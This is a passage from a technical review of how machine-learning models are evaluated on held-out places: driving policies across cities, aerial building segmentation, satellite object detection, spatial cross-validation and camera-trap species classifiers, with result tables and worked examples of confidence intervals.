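| Detection, mAP | 16.5 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| Detection, NDS | 34.8 | 28.1 | 34.0 |
| Road area, mean IoU | 76.0 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| Planning, average distance from the human path | 0.87 m | 1.05 m | 0.98 m |
| Planning, collision rate | 0.37% | 0.44% | 0.35% |

NDS, the nuScenes detection score, combines mAP with errors in properties such as an object's size and direction. IoU is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover. For the IoU figures here, a cell counts as part of a region if the model gives it a probability of at least 40%.

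The comparison resembles mixed-to-test, since both models are tested on the same Boston scenes. But the two-city model has 28,130 training samples and the Singapore model only 12,435, so part of the gap may come from the amount of data. The two-city model may also have trained on the test streets, because so many streets appear on both sides of the standard nuScenes split. That could explain why the gap is by far the largest for labelling the road area, the task that depends most on fixed layout. A fairer comparison would train the two-city model on a total of 12,435 samples, with none from the tested Boston streets.

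As a remedy, Qian and colleagues propose CityGen, which generates training images. It keeps the lanes and object positions from labelled Singapore scenes, so the labels stay valid, and draws them in the style of Boston using descriptions of unlabelled Boston images. Detection mAP was 13.1 with the Boston descriptions and 11.2 with descriptions of Singapore, so the Boston style accounts for much of the gain. However, Boston is not completely unseen, because CityGen uses images from it. CityGen also changes only the appearance of the city, so the generated streets keep Singapore's lane layouts, with traffic on the left.

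#### Why one source city is a special case

Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston. A model trained only on Singapore scenes can learn as a fixed rule that oncoming cars pass on the driver's right, because no training example contradicts it. If the training data also included right-hand traffic, the model would have to infer the driving side from lane markings, signs or other cars, and it could use the same cues in a new city.

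The same problem applies to anything that is constant within one city, such as its vegetation or style of road markings. The three Singapore districts differ in some ways, but a model can't learn from them what changes between cities. Methods such as CORAL and IRM compare sites during training, so they could only train a model to ignore differences between the districts. The nuScenes splits of Lilja and colleagues are easier in this respect because the pool includes Boston and at least one Singapore district.

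A single source doesn't always lead to a large loss. The model that Koh and colleagues moved from New York to California lost only a point, but both places drive on the right and it only had to say which kinds of object were in the image. Transfer from Boston to Singapore is harder. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive on Boston alone:

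| Test area | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The collision rate is five times as high in Holland Village as in Queenstown, although both are in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. A single rate for Singapore would not show that difference. Adapting the model during the test reduced the distance error in all three districts, but it remained well above Boston's. *RoCA* (2025) also tests planners trained in one city on another, and finds that its own method transfers better than its baseline before any adaptation.

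### Adapting to a city from its map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates the effect of a city being new from the effect of it being hard to drive in. The researchers trained one driving policy, a model that chooses the car's next movement, to copy human drivers in 3,200 recorded scenarios from Boston, and another in 3,200 from Singapore. The policies receive the positions of nearby roads and vehicles instead of camera images, so the look of a city can't affect them. A drive succeeds if the car gets within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds.

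| Policy | Success in Boston | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the same city | 55.8% | 55.5% |
| Trained in the other city | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| Trained in the other city, test map mirrored | 38.2% | 44.0% |

This comparison uses only test scores and equal amounts of training data. Policies trained and tested in the same city score about the same in Boston and Singapore. Training in the other city lowers the score by 19 points in Boston and 13 in Singapore. The Singapore training and test scenarios share the roads of one district, so the policy trained there may also benefit from knowing those roads.

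Mirroring the test map turns left-hand traffic into right-hand traffic and vice versa, but it recovered less than 2 points in each direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that road shapes, junctions and traffic patterns matter more than the driving side. This conclusion applies to policies that receive the road layout as coordinates. The driving side might have a larger effect on a camera-based model, which would also receive images of signs and cars from unfamiliar angles.

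Their method, NOMAD, adapts the Boston policy using Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density:

1. A simple program places vehicles and goals on the map, creating eight scenarios for each of 3,200 map segments.
2. Copies of the policy drive all the vehicles. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
3. The policy learns from these rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the human-like behaviour it learned in Boston.

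The training objective is roughly

maximize: expected reward − 0.08 · D(π_0 ‖ π)

where π_0 is the original policy, π is the adapted one and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is large when the new policy gives little probability to actions that the original considered likely.

Success in Singapore rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the saved version of the policy. A realism score based on comparison with human drives rose from 0.68 to about 0.76. The share of drives that failed after leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%.

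A policy trained on human drives in Singapore succeeded only 55.5% of the time, so most of this gain can't come from closing the gap between the cities. Practice in simulation also corrected weaknesses that the policy that imitated human drivers had in its original city. To see what the Singapore map added, Wang and colleagues gave the policy the same kind of practice in Boston and tested it in Singapore. Its success rate rose but levelled off well below NOMAD's. Adding the 3,200 human drives from Singapore to training in simulation gave only a modest further gain over NOMAD.

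After this adaptation, Singapore is no longer a held-out city as the term is used here, because training includes its map and the test roads, though not its human drives. Wang and colleagues take the traffic densities and speed limits from recorded training data, approximating the speed limits by the fastest initial speed in each segment. They say other sources could supply both, and moderate errors in density made little difference.

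The simulator leaves out perception and vehicle physics, and policies struggled with parked cars and with car parks missing from the map. In the main test, the same policy drove all the vehicles. When the vehicles around the tested one instead followed their recorded paths, success was lower, although NOMAD still clearly beat the unadapted policy.

### Held-out towns in simulation

*Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to change only the roads between training and testing. Agents train in Town05 and Town06 and are tested in Town03 and Town04, always at noon in clear weather with no other traffic. Each town has six fixed routes. The agents see one front camera and learn partly by practising in their own predictions of what will happen next.

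| Agent | Success, Town03 | Success, Town04 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.3% | 33.4% |
| With altered images | 29.5% | 80.0% |
| With a penalty for features that reveal the town | 28.3% | 82.5% |
| Khanzada and Kwon's method | 36.6% | 85.6% |

Their method combines a penalty of the third kind with a second task, predicting CLIP's representation of future camera views. Each part did much worse alone. With their version of the penalty but no prediction task, the agent barely moved and never reached a goal. With only two training towns, the penalty trains the agent to hide which of the two it is in, which doesn't necessarily make it ignore the features of a third. Altering the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images already produced most of the gain, even though lighting and weather did not change.

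The best agent succeeded more than twice as often in Town04 as in Town03, but success also depended heavily on the route. In Town03, the agent trained with altered images succeeded in 98% of attempts on one route, 74% on another and none on the other four. Khanzada and Kwon give a 95% confidence interval of 30.5% to 42.7% for their method in Town03, but it reflects only the variation between five training runs. Because the test used only six routes, the uncertainty about success on other routes in the town is much larger.

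Some failures may result mostly from missing directions rather than unfamiliar road shapes. The agent gets no directions, so at a junction its input doesn't indicate whether the route turns left or continues straight. It can memorize the turn in a training town but has to guess in a new one. Khanzada and Kwon chose the saved version of each agent by its success in the training towns but don't report those scores, so the gap between training and new towns is unknown. A test with directions, and with new routes in Town05 and Town06, would separate the effect of unfamiliar roads from that of missing directions.

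## Aerial and satellite images: buildings and objects in unseen cities

A network trained to find buildings in aerial images can learn only what they look like in its training images. *Can Semantic Labeling Methods Generalize to Any City?* (Maggiori, Tarabalka and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on a semi-rural part of France. On images of Zurich, it marked most of the lake as a building, although the French images had also included water. Earlier benchmarks were unlikely to expose such failures because they took their test pixels or tiles from gaps inside the training area. The model had often trained on the area next to the test location, as with the shared streets in driving data.

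### The Inria dataset

Maggiori and colleagues built a dataset of ten areas, named after the French research institute Inria, and held out five of them:

- Training: Austin, Chicago, Kitsap County (Washington State), Vienna and West Tyrol
- Test: Bellingham (also in Washington State), San Francisco, Bloomington (Indiana), Innsbruck and East Tyrol

Each area covers 81 square kilometres, divided into 36 square tiles, and each pixel is 30 centimetres wide. The model marks every pixel as building or not building, and the labels come from official property records. Maggiori and colleagues rejected Seattle and Spokane because the building outlines there were offset from the images, a similar problem to the one that may explain Kitchener's low scores in Auto Arborist. They keep the test labels secret, and teams submit their predictions to a contest.

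The held-out areas deliberately resemble the training areas. Both groups include dense and sparse places in the United States and Austria. San Francisco is the held-out counterpart of Chicago, Innsbruck of Vienna, and East Tyrol of West Tyrol. The images of East and West Tyrol come from different flights, so the light differs, but the region is the same. A city in India or Nigeria could be much harder for a model trained on these five areas.

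The main score is the IoU of the building class, which measures how well predicted and real buildings overlap. Accuracy would be misleading here. On new tiles from Kitsap County, the best of three networks classified 98.9% of the pixels correctly, but its IoU was only 51.5%. These figures imply that buildings cover at most about 2% of those tiles, so a prediction that marked no buildings would be about 98% accurate.

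Maggiori and colleagues held out five tiles from each training area, which allows an in-distribution (ID) comparison. The table gives IoU in per cent. The "pooled" scores are theirs, and the means are unweighted averages of their scores for each area.

| Network | Training areas, pooled | Test areas, pooled | Gap | Training areas, mean | Test areas, mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 53.8 | 42.2 | 11.6 | 48.5 | 41.1 | 7.4 |
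| Skip | 63.0 | 55.8 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 54.8 | 3.4 |
| MLP | 64.7 | 59.3 | 5.4 | 60.8 | 58.3 | 2.5 |

The basic network produces blurred outlines. The other two combine its coarse features with finer ones, which raised the scores everywhere and more than halved the gap for the MLP network.

The pooled score counts all pixels together, so areas with many buildings have more influence. San Francisco makes up about 45% of the pooled test score for the MLP network, and Bloomington about 13%. When each area counts equally, the gap between training and test areas is only 2.5 points, and Vienna accounts for all of it. The network scored 72.1 in Vienna and averaged 58.0 in the other four training areas, slightly below its average in the five test areas.

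This comparison covers only five training areas and five test areas, so easier test areas may be hiding a drop in performance on unseen cities. Training on some tiles from San Francisco and testing on the rest would settle the question for that city, but outside researchers can't do this because its labels are secret. They can instead hold out Vienna or Chicago, whose labels are public, and compare the result with that of a network trained on part of the same city.

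### The first year of the contest

By 2018 the best entries scored about 13 points higher than the MLP network. *Large-scale semantic classification* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports the four leading methods after the first year. They came from Duke University, the National University of Singapore, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the company Raisa Energy.

| Test area | MLP, 2017 | Duke | NUS | ONERA | Raisa |
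|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingham | 56.1 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| Bloomington | 50.4 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 68.1 | 60.8 |
| Innsbruck | 61.0 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 70.1 |
| San Francisco | 61.4 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| East Tyrol | 62.5 | 74.7 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Pooled | 59.3 | 72.6 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| Mean of the five areas | 58.3 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 71.0 | 69.0 |

Duke won by a tenth of a point, although its method was best only in San Francisco. If each area had counted equally, NUS would have won by almost a point. A team that wants to map small towns like Bloomington would do better with the third-placed method.

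Duke's network was a U-Net, a common design for labelling pixels, with half the usual number of filters in each layer. Part of its advantage came from patch size. The team trained it on patches 572 pixels wide but labelled the test cities in patches 2,636 pixels wide, which leaves fewer edges, where U-Nets predict poorly. Larger patches don't specifically help with unfamiliar cities and would probably have raised the score in Chicago too. The rise in the test score from 59 to 73 is therefore not evidence that the gap between known and unknown cities narrowed.

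The Inria split has no out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set. The Duke team validated on the first five tiles of each training city, so it chose its settings on cities the model had also trained on. A team could instead set aside one whole training city for validation, which would reduce its training data by a fifth.

### Cities seen and unseen in training

Maggiori and colleagues concluded that their network generalized well to different cities. But *Do Deep Learning Models Generalize to Overhead Imagery from Novel Geographic Domains?* (2020) found that networks that outline buildings generalized poorly to places missing from their training images. The paper tested them on xGD, a benchmark it introduced for "cross-geographical domain" adaptation and built from public data.

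The two conclusions differ partly because they rely on different standards. Maggiori and colleagues judged an IoU of about 60% in new cities to be satisfactory in itself, whereas a network is usually said to generalize poorly when it does worse in new places than in places in its training data. An IoU of 60% can be useful for a rough map and still be well below what training on local images would achieve.

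xGD also compared large and small networks. A large network can memorize more about its training cities, so it might be expected to lose more in new ones. But large networks pretrained on ImageNet did as well as small ones in unseen places, and sometimes better. Pretraining may be part of the reason, since Miller and colleagues found that pretrained and untrained networks followed different trends on camera traps. The result doesn't mean that the choice of network is unimportant, because in Vyskočil and Picek's camera-trap tests the network with the best ID score had the worst OOD score.

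### Climate zones, floods and hurricanes

The Inria test has a single class and places chosen to resemble each other. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, chose harder shifts. They made three datasets in which the site is larger than a city:

- Climate zones: a detector finds objects of 16 classes in tropical, dry or temperate regions. The images come from xView, a worldwide collection with 60 classes. Al-Emadi and colleagues kept only classes with at least 30 examples in every zone.
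- Floods: the detector finds buildings and labels them damaged or undamaged, in India or the United States.
- Hurricanes: the task is the same, with images taken after the hurricanes Florence, Michael, Harvey and Matthew.

Of the six detectors tested, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, TOOD and DINO were trained only on images with boxes, while Grounding DINO and GLIP were also pretrained with text. The score is mAP averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so a box must fit tightly to count as correct at the higher thresholds.

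In the single-source experiments, each detector trained on one zone, country or hurricane. In the multi-source experiments, it trained on all but one zone or hurricane. The published scores appear to keep the test images fixed. For each target, the ID score is the average for detectors that had trained on the target, alone or with others, and the OOD score is for detectors that had not. These are the results for Grounding DINO, which was the best or nearly the best detector on most targets:

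| Target | Single source, ID | Single source, OOD | Multi-source, ID | Multi-source, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | 12.9 | 7.5 | 13.1 | 8.8 |
| Dry zone | 10.8 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Temperate zone | 13.1 | 7.1 | 13.1 | 9.3 |
| Floods, India | 6.7 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Floods, United States | 31.3 | 10.8 | – | – |
| Hurricane Florence | 39.3 | 17.4 | 39.6 | 28.2 |
| Hurricane Michael | 24.2 | 9.3 | 24.3 | 12.8 |
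| Hurricane Harvey | 31.0 | 7.7 | 32.2 | 9.4 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The losses are large compared with those in the Inria data. In the flood data, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 25.5 to 1.8 in the United States, too low to be useful. Grounding DINO and GLIP kept more of their performance, possibly because their earlier training covered far more varied images.

The dry zone seems to be an exception, losing less than a point, but differences in the amount of training data probably hide part of the effect. The dry-zone training set has about 43,000 labelled objects, compared with 117,000 in the tropical zone and 125,000 in the temperate zone, so a detector trained elsewhere had nearly three times as many examples as one trained on the dry zone itself. For the other two targets, the imbalance increases the measured loss, because one of the two outside sources is the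 small dry-zone set. The multi-source figures are somewhat fairer, and the dry zone still has the smallest loss of the three zones in them.

Training on several sources improved detection in unseen places. Grounding DINO's OOD score rose on every target with both single-source and multi-source results, and its ID score hardly changed except in the dry zone. Most of the other detectors showed the same pattern, though gains on Matthew were small or absent. The largest improvement was on Florence, where GLIP's score rose from 19.0 to 30.7.

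The comparison exaggerates the benefit of variety in two ways. First, adding sources also adds data, and Al-Emadi and colleagues don't report a test with equal amounts. Second, the single-source OOD score is an average over the possible sources. If training on one other hurricane works well for Florence and training on either of two others works badly, a detector trained on all three will beat the average even if it only matches the one trained on the best source. Pooling still makes sense for a team that doesn't know in advance which source is best.

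The hurricanes differ in damage as well as in landscape. In the training data, about 21% of the labelled buildings are damaged after Florence and 82% after Matthew. Because of this label shift, a detector trained on Florence may predict too few damaged buildings on Matthew. Even detectors trained on Matthew scored no higher than 3.7 on it, and Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect faulty labels and class imbalance. They report each loss as a percentage of the ID score, so for Matthew, differences of about one or two points become drops of more than 50%.

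When detectors moved from the tropical to the dry zone, assigning the wrong class to objects was the main cause of lost performance, ahead of missed objects and false alarms. Results were similar for camera traps and street trees, where finding an object also carried over to a new place better than naming it.

### CityRep: new blocks in familiar cities

City planners often need to predict a quantity, such as population density, for every part of a city. *CITYREP* tests 11 ways of turning maps, satellite images or street photographs into numerical representations for such predictions. It covers London, New York, Singapore, Sydney, Mumbai, Nairobi, Jakarta and Cape Town. Its eight tasks include predicting road density, economic output, air pollution and surface temperature. For each city and task, a small network learns to predict the quantity from the fixed representation.

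The benchmark holds out a fifth of the blocks in its ten-by-ten grid, and repeats this with five random choices of blocks. Because every city also supplies training blocks, the scores don't measure performance in an unseen city. The paper leaves that test to future research.

Most tasks use R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

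Here y_i is the true value at place i, ŷ_i is the prediction and ȳ is the average true value. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts ȳ, and can be negative. If the true values in a test block are all similar, R² can be very low even when the errors are modest.

The paper also repeats the experiment with a grid of 20 by 20 smaller blocks, which puts test places closer to training places. These are the average R² scores for four representations:

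| Representation | Temperature, 10 × 10 | Temperature, 20 × 20 | Road density, 10 × 10 | Road density, 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | 0.378 | 0.720 | 0.144 | 0.191 |
| CityFM (map data) | 0.496 | 0.693 | 0.187 | 0.230 |
| TESSERA (satellite) | 0.465 | 0.600 | 0.631 | 0.640 |
| AlphaEarth (satellite) | 0.509 | 0.612 | 0.601 | 0.617 |

AlphaEarth is the best of the 11 representations for predicting temperature when the blocks are large, but the representation containing only longitude and latitude is best when they are small. Temperature changes gradually across a city, so a nearby training block gives a good estimate even without information about trees, roofs or roads. Road density varies from street to street, and the satellite representations perform much better than coordinates at predicting it with either block size.

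The temperature labels may make interpolation even easier. The satellite measures temperature in pixels about a kilometre wide, while London has roughly a hundred temperature labels for each square of that size, so many neighbouring labels probably repeat or smooth a single measurement. A random split would put copies of that measurement in both the training and test sets. Consistent with this, the paper finds that random splits inflate the scores most for finely divided tasks such as temperature and population.

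### Spatial autocorrelation

Nearby places tend to have similar values, which is called spatial autocorrelation. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed how badly this can distort a test in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They tried to predict forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare, across central Africa. Their data came from more than 190,000 inventory plots with 11.8 million trees, combined into squares one kilometre wide. The model used 36 variables, such as rainfall, slope and the colour of the forest in satellite images.

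Ploton and colleagues first split the squares at random into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. The R² was 0.53. They then grouped the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 kilometres across and held out whole clusters. R² fell to 0.14, and the typical error was 77.5 tonnes per hectare, little better than the 82 tonnes from always predicting the average.

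A further test measured how the score depends on distance. For each test square, they removed all training squares within a given radius, trained again and predicted the biomass:

| Radius without training data | R² |
|---|---|
| 0 km | 0.50 |
| 50 km | About 0.15 |
| More than 100 km | About 0 |

A model given only coordinates did about as well at every radius. Ploton and colleagues also reversed the task and predicted each square's location from the 36 variables, with an error of about 25 kilometres. The combination of rainfall, slope and colour was evidently specific enough to show roughly where a square was. The model could therefore match a square to nearby training squares and output their biomass, just as a camera-trap model can output "raccoon" based on a familiar log.

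### The dispute over spatial splits

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, can greatly overstate the errors in a finished map when those parts are whole clusters of samples. A map of a sampled region includes many places close to a sample, where predictions are good. Holding out whole clusters tests only places far from any training data, so it measures error only in the most difficult parts of the map.

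An example shows when this matters. Suppose a city has 100 blocks, and surveyors have measured the buildings in 60 of them, chosen at random. A model must estimate building heights in the other 40. Its average error is 2 metres in a block next to a surveyed one and 5 metres in a more isolated block. With 60 blocks surveyed, 39 of the missing 40 might have a surveyed neighbour, so the true average error would be

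(39 × 2 + 1 × 5) / 40 ≈ 2.1 metres

A random split of the 60 surveyed blocks gives about the same figure, because most test blocks also have a neighbour in the training set. If the makers instead train on the western half and test on the eastern half, most test blocks have no such neighbour and the error is about 5 metres. Based on that error, the city might reject a map that is good enough for its purpose.

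If the same model had to map a second city that nobody has surveyed, the 2-metre error from the random split would be far too low an estimate, because no block there has a surveyed neighbour. The east-west split is closer to this task, but its 5-metre error could also be too low if the second city has towers and the first has none.

Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument in a region of the Amazon, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so that they could calculate a model's real error everywhere and compare it with each estimate. For each of three layouts (evenly spread, random and clustered), they drew 500 training samples of 500 squares. Ordinary random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the even and random layouts but underestimated the error for the clustered one. Both spatial methods overestimated the error, and the one that removed all training data within 350 kilometres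 of each test square did so severely.

Their preferred solution is a probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known, non-zero chance of being tested. Some test places will then lie next to training places, but about as often as places across the whole map do, so the estimate is unbiased without any correction for autocorrelation. This requires new measurements, which many projects can't afford.

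The two experiments are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Ploton and colleagues used data from logging concessions, where plots were densely clustered with large unsampled areas between the clusters. Wadoux and colleagues also found that random cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered samples. They object that spatial splits force a model to predict under conditions absent from its training data. This applies less to the distance experiment, because Ploton and colleagues discarded test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data. That check could still miss new combinations of values that were each within range.

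Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommended dividing spatial data into blocks, but warned that this can remove whole ranges of conditions from training and so overstate the error a model would make when filling gaps in the data.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, treat filling gaps and mapping a new region as two ends of a continuum. For each place on the map, they measure the distance to the nearest training point. They then choose the split so that distances between test and training points have a similar distribution. For the half-surveyed city, this produces a nearly random split. If the surveyors had covered only the centre, the method would hold out larger areas.

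Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with a moderately uneven sample and with a region that had no samples. Matching the distances gave reliable estimates for every sampled region, but no kind of cross-validation worked for the unsampled one. Even the spatial splits, which had overestimated the error elsewhere, underestimated it there. A new region may have conditions or relationships that are missing from the data, and these can't be detected from distance. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a score only for the parts of a map whose conditions resemble those in training. In their experiment, doing so brought the estimates closer to the true error.

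A probability sample for a benchmark such as Inria's would consist of cities drawn at random from all those where someone might use the model. Maggiori and colleagues could choose only places with open images and accurate building records, which they found in parts of the United States and Austria. Their test therefore measures performance in new cities of that kind, whereas a random sample of the world's cities would include many unlike any of the ten in the benchmark.

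## Camera-trap classifiers tested on collections left out of training

The supply of public data also limits how well researchers can test camera-trap models, because recent species classifiers have trained on many of the labelled collections that anyone can download. Researchers can still hold out individual cameras from those collections, as iWildCam does, but the training data then includes other cameras from the same projects. These often stand in the same forest, and the same people label their images. An organization that downloads a finished model will usually run it in its own project, which supplied no training images. A test closer to this use treats a whole collection as the site and leaves out everything that a project, or even a country, has contributed.

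### New cameras in familiar projects

Clarfeld, Gieder and colleagues (2025) used the looser design in *DeepFaune New England*. They pooled images from more than a dozen sources, mostly camera-trap projects in North America, and made sure that no camera location appeared in both training and test. Their model correctly classified 97% of the test images, which cover 24 classes. That figure is a fair guide to the model's accuracy when a Vermont agency adds a camera to a project already in the pool, but a weaker guide to its accuracy on a new project elsewhere.

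"Held out" can also mean only that the recordings are new. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for African tropical forests on three sets of videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda. The model was right on 89% of the animal videos from the forest interior, 86% from the park edge and 72% from riverbanks. None of these videos was in the training pool, but the project that recorded them had supplied about two-thirds of the training videos. The low riverbank score suggests that a new habitat can reduce accuracy even when the training data includes videos from the same project. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports scores for its detector of British mammals only on images from the same pool as its training data, and warns that the scores may not hold at a new partner's site.

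### Three African collections

Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, applied the stricter design to DeepFaune-SSA, a model that identifies 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animals. MegaDetector finds each animal, and a classifier then identifies it from the cropped image. The classifier's data were 52,292 images from Snapshot Safari (a group of African camera-trap projects), Nigeria and other African partners.

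For the OOD test, Fergus used three collections from LILA BC, a public library of camera-trap images. He excluded its Snapshot Safari and Wildlife Conservation Society collections because the training data draw on them. He took at most 1,000 images of each class from each collection so that common animals would not dominate. YOLOv10x, the comparison model in the table, comes from his own group and detects and classifies animals in a single step.

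| Collection | Habitat | Images | DeepFaune-SSA | YOLOv10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert Lion, Namibia | Desert | 9,272 | 91.3% | 64.3% |
| Maasai Mara, Kenya | Savanna | 10,803 | 89.4% | 54.2% |
| Nkhotakota, Malawi | Woodland | 11,056 | 89.7% | 48.8% |
| All | | 31,131 | 90.1% | 55.6% |

The accuracies leave out 3,453 images whose labels match the model's classes only at the level of genus.

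Fergus also searched for copies of training images in the test set and found no identical files. He then compared perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves an image. This produced 7,042 suspected near-duplicates. He compared their pixels and looked at the images, and found that none were real matches.

On crops from new cameras in the training projects, the classifier had a macro F1 of 99.1. On the three left-out collections, the full system had a macro F1 of 90.2. The difference can't be attributed only to the change of collection, because the first score excludes detection errors and the two tests contain different mixes of species. But MegaDetector missed the animal in only 1.6% of the images from the left-out collections, so most of the errors there came from classifying the animals.

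The model misidentified 93 impalas as common duikers, 90 spotted hyenas as jackals, 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos. Many of these mistakes were on infrared images taken at night. The test collections contain no giant pangolins or bongos, so a list of the species around each camera might have prevented the last two kinds of error.

YOLOv10x and a newer model, YOLO26x, were trained on the same regional images. Each detected no animal in about a quarter of the test images and identified the animal correctly in 72% of the rest. Fergus attributes their low scores to the single-step design, since the training data were the same. But only the regional data were the same. MegaDetector was trained on millions of images from many other projects, and this extra training may matter as much as the two-step design.

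### SpeciesNet in new projects

SpeciesNet, Google's global classifier, also uses MegaDetector to find animals. Birch and Morris (2026) say in *Where wild things roam* that it was trained on over 65 million images to recognize 2,498 categories. When its confidence in a species is too low, it outputs a genus, a family or just "animal". On camera-trap projects that Google held out for testing, it gave a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those species labels were correct.

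Fergus ran SpeciesNet on the three African collections, with its filter set to each collection's country. It identified only 57% of the images to species level, but 93.6% of those identifications were correct. The loss in these collections therefore appeared mostly as less specific labels, while the share of wrong species names hardly rose. Part of the change may be due to differences in the species covered by the two tests.

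Fergus counted every coarser label as an error, which put SpeciesNet's overall accuracy at 53.0%. Another 31.7% of its answers were correct but coarse, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. A ranger who wants rhino alerts can't use such answers, but an ecologist sorting a million images might accept them. SpeciesNet's accuracy was lowest in the Malawian woodland, at 34.2%. It recognized at most 22% of the roan antelopes, aardvarks, helmeted guineafowl, rhinos and common duikers, and labelled some Namibian rhinos as elephants or warthogs.

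Magaldi and colleagues report that in an earlier test on videos from Kibale, the first version of DeepForestVision beat SpeciesNet by 37.7% in accuracy. SpeciesNet was built for photographs, so the researchers had to adapt it to video, which may have lowered its accuracy.

### Confidence intervals from cameras

Fergus gives a 95% confidence interval of 89.4% to 90.8% for DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy. He computed it by resampling clusters of images instead of single images. A cluster is all the test images from one camera location, except in the Desert Lion collection, which doesn't identify its cameras. There, a cluster is one sequence of images. The test has 5,632 clusters, and the method works as follows:

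1. Draw 5,632 clusters at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some clusters come up several times, and on average about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Pool the images from the drawn clusters, counting a cluster twice if it came up twice, and compute the accuracy.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Sort the 1,000 accuracies and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

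Drawing whole clusters matters because a model's results on images from the same camera tend to be correlated. The images share a background, an angle and a set of local animals, and the model may misclassify the same hyena in every frame of a burst.

Suppose a team tests a model on 10,000 images, 2,000 from each of five cameras. The model's accuracy on the five cameras is 95%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 60%, which averages 80%. If the images were independent, the confidence interval would run from 79.2% to 80.8%. If the team instead resamples the five cameras with replacement, one draw might contain cameras with 95%, 95%, 85%, 70% and 70%, which average 83%, and the next might average 73%. The resulting interval runs from about 68% to 91%.

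The standard error of the average over these five cameras is about 6.5 percentage points. To find how many independent images would leave the same uncertainty, we can solve

0.065² = 0.8 × 0.2 / n

which gives n ≈ 38. For predicting the average accuracy at new cameras, the 10,000 images are worth about as much as 38 images that each come from a different, randomly chosen camera. Another 10,000 images from the same five would hardly help, because they would only measure more exactly how the model does at those five. Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, since five cameras can't represent the full variety of cameras. It also describes an average, and the accuracy at any one new camera could lie well outside it.

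The African test has a much larger effective sample. Its interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the images were independent, so its 27,678 scored images are equivalent to roughly 7,000 independent ones. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because several Desert Lion sequences can come from the same camera.

The resampling also uses the same three collections every time, so the interval reflects only how accuracy might vary with other cameras in those three projects. Accuracy on a project in Botswana could fall outside it. Three collections are too few to estimate how much accuracy varies between projects. DeepFaune-SSA's three scores are encouraging because they lie within 2 points of each other, while YOLOv10x's differ by more than 15.

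### DeepFaune-UK: keeping bursts together

Fergus's October 2026 study, *Standing on Open Shoulders*, did a similar test in Britain. It fine-tuned DeepFaune, a French consortium's classifier for European animals, on 28 British classes. The resulting model, DeepFaune-UK, distinguishes red from grey squirrels, which DeepFaune does not.

The training archive contains many bursts, so the study sorted the images into groups and kept each group on one side of the split. Two images belong together if their file names show that they come from the same event, for example from one camera within the same ten-minute window. File names gave such information for only 38% of the archive's 48,364 images, so the study also compared the images themselves. It linked images i and j if

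cos(e_i, e_j) ≥ 0.92, or d(h_i, h_j) ≤ 2 and cos(e_i, e_j) ≥ 0.80

Here e_i is the embedding of image i, h_i is its 64-bit perceptual hash, and d is the number of bits that differ between two hashes. A hash match alone isn't enough, because dark night images can have similar hashes whatever they show. If frame 1 matches frame 2 and frame 2 matches frame 3, all three stay together, even if frames 1 and 3 don't match.

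A later check found no near-copies of training images in the validation or test sets. But 16% to 18% of the images in those sets had the same camera view as a training image, with a different animal. Grouping bursts removes near-copies but does not restrict the test to new cameras.

### MammalWeb and its hidden overlap

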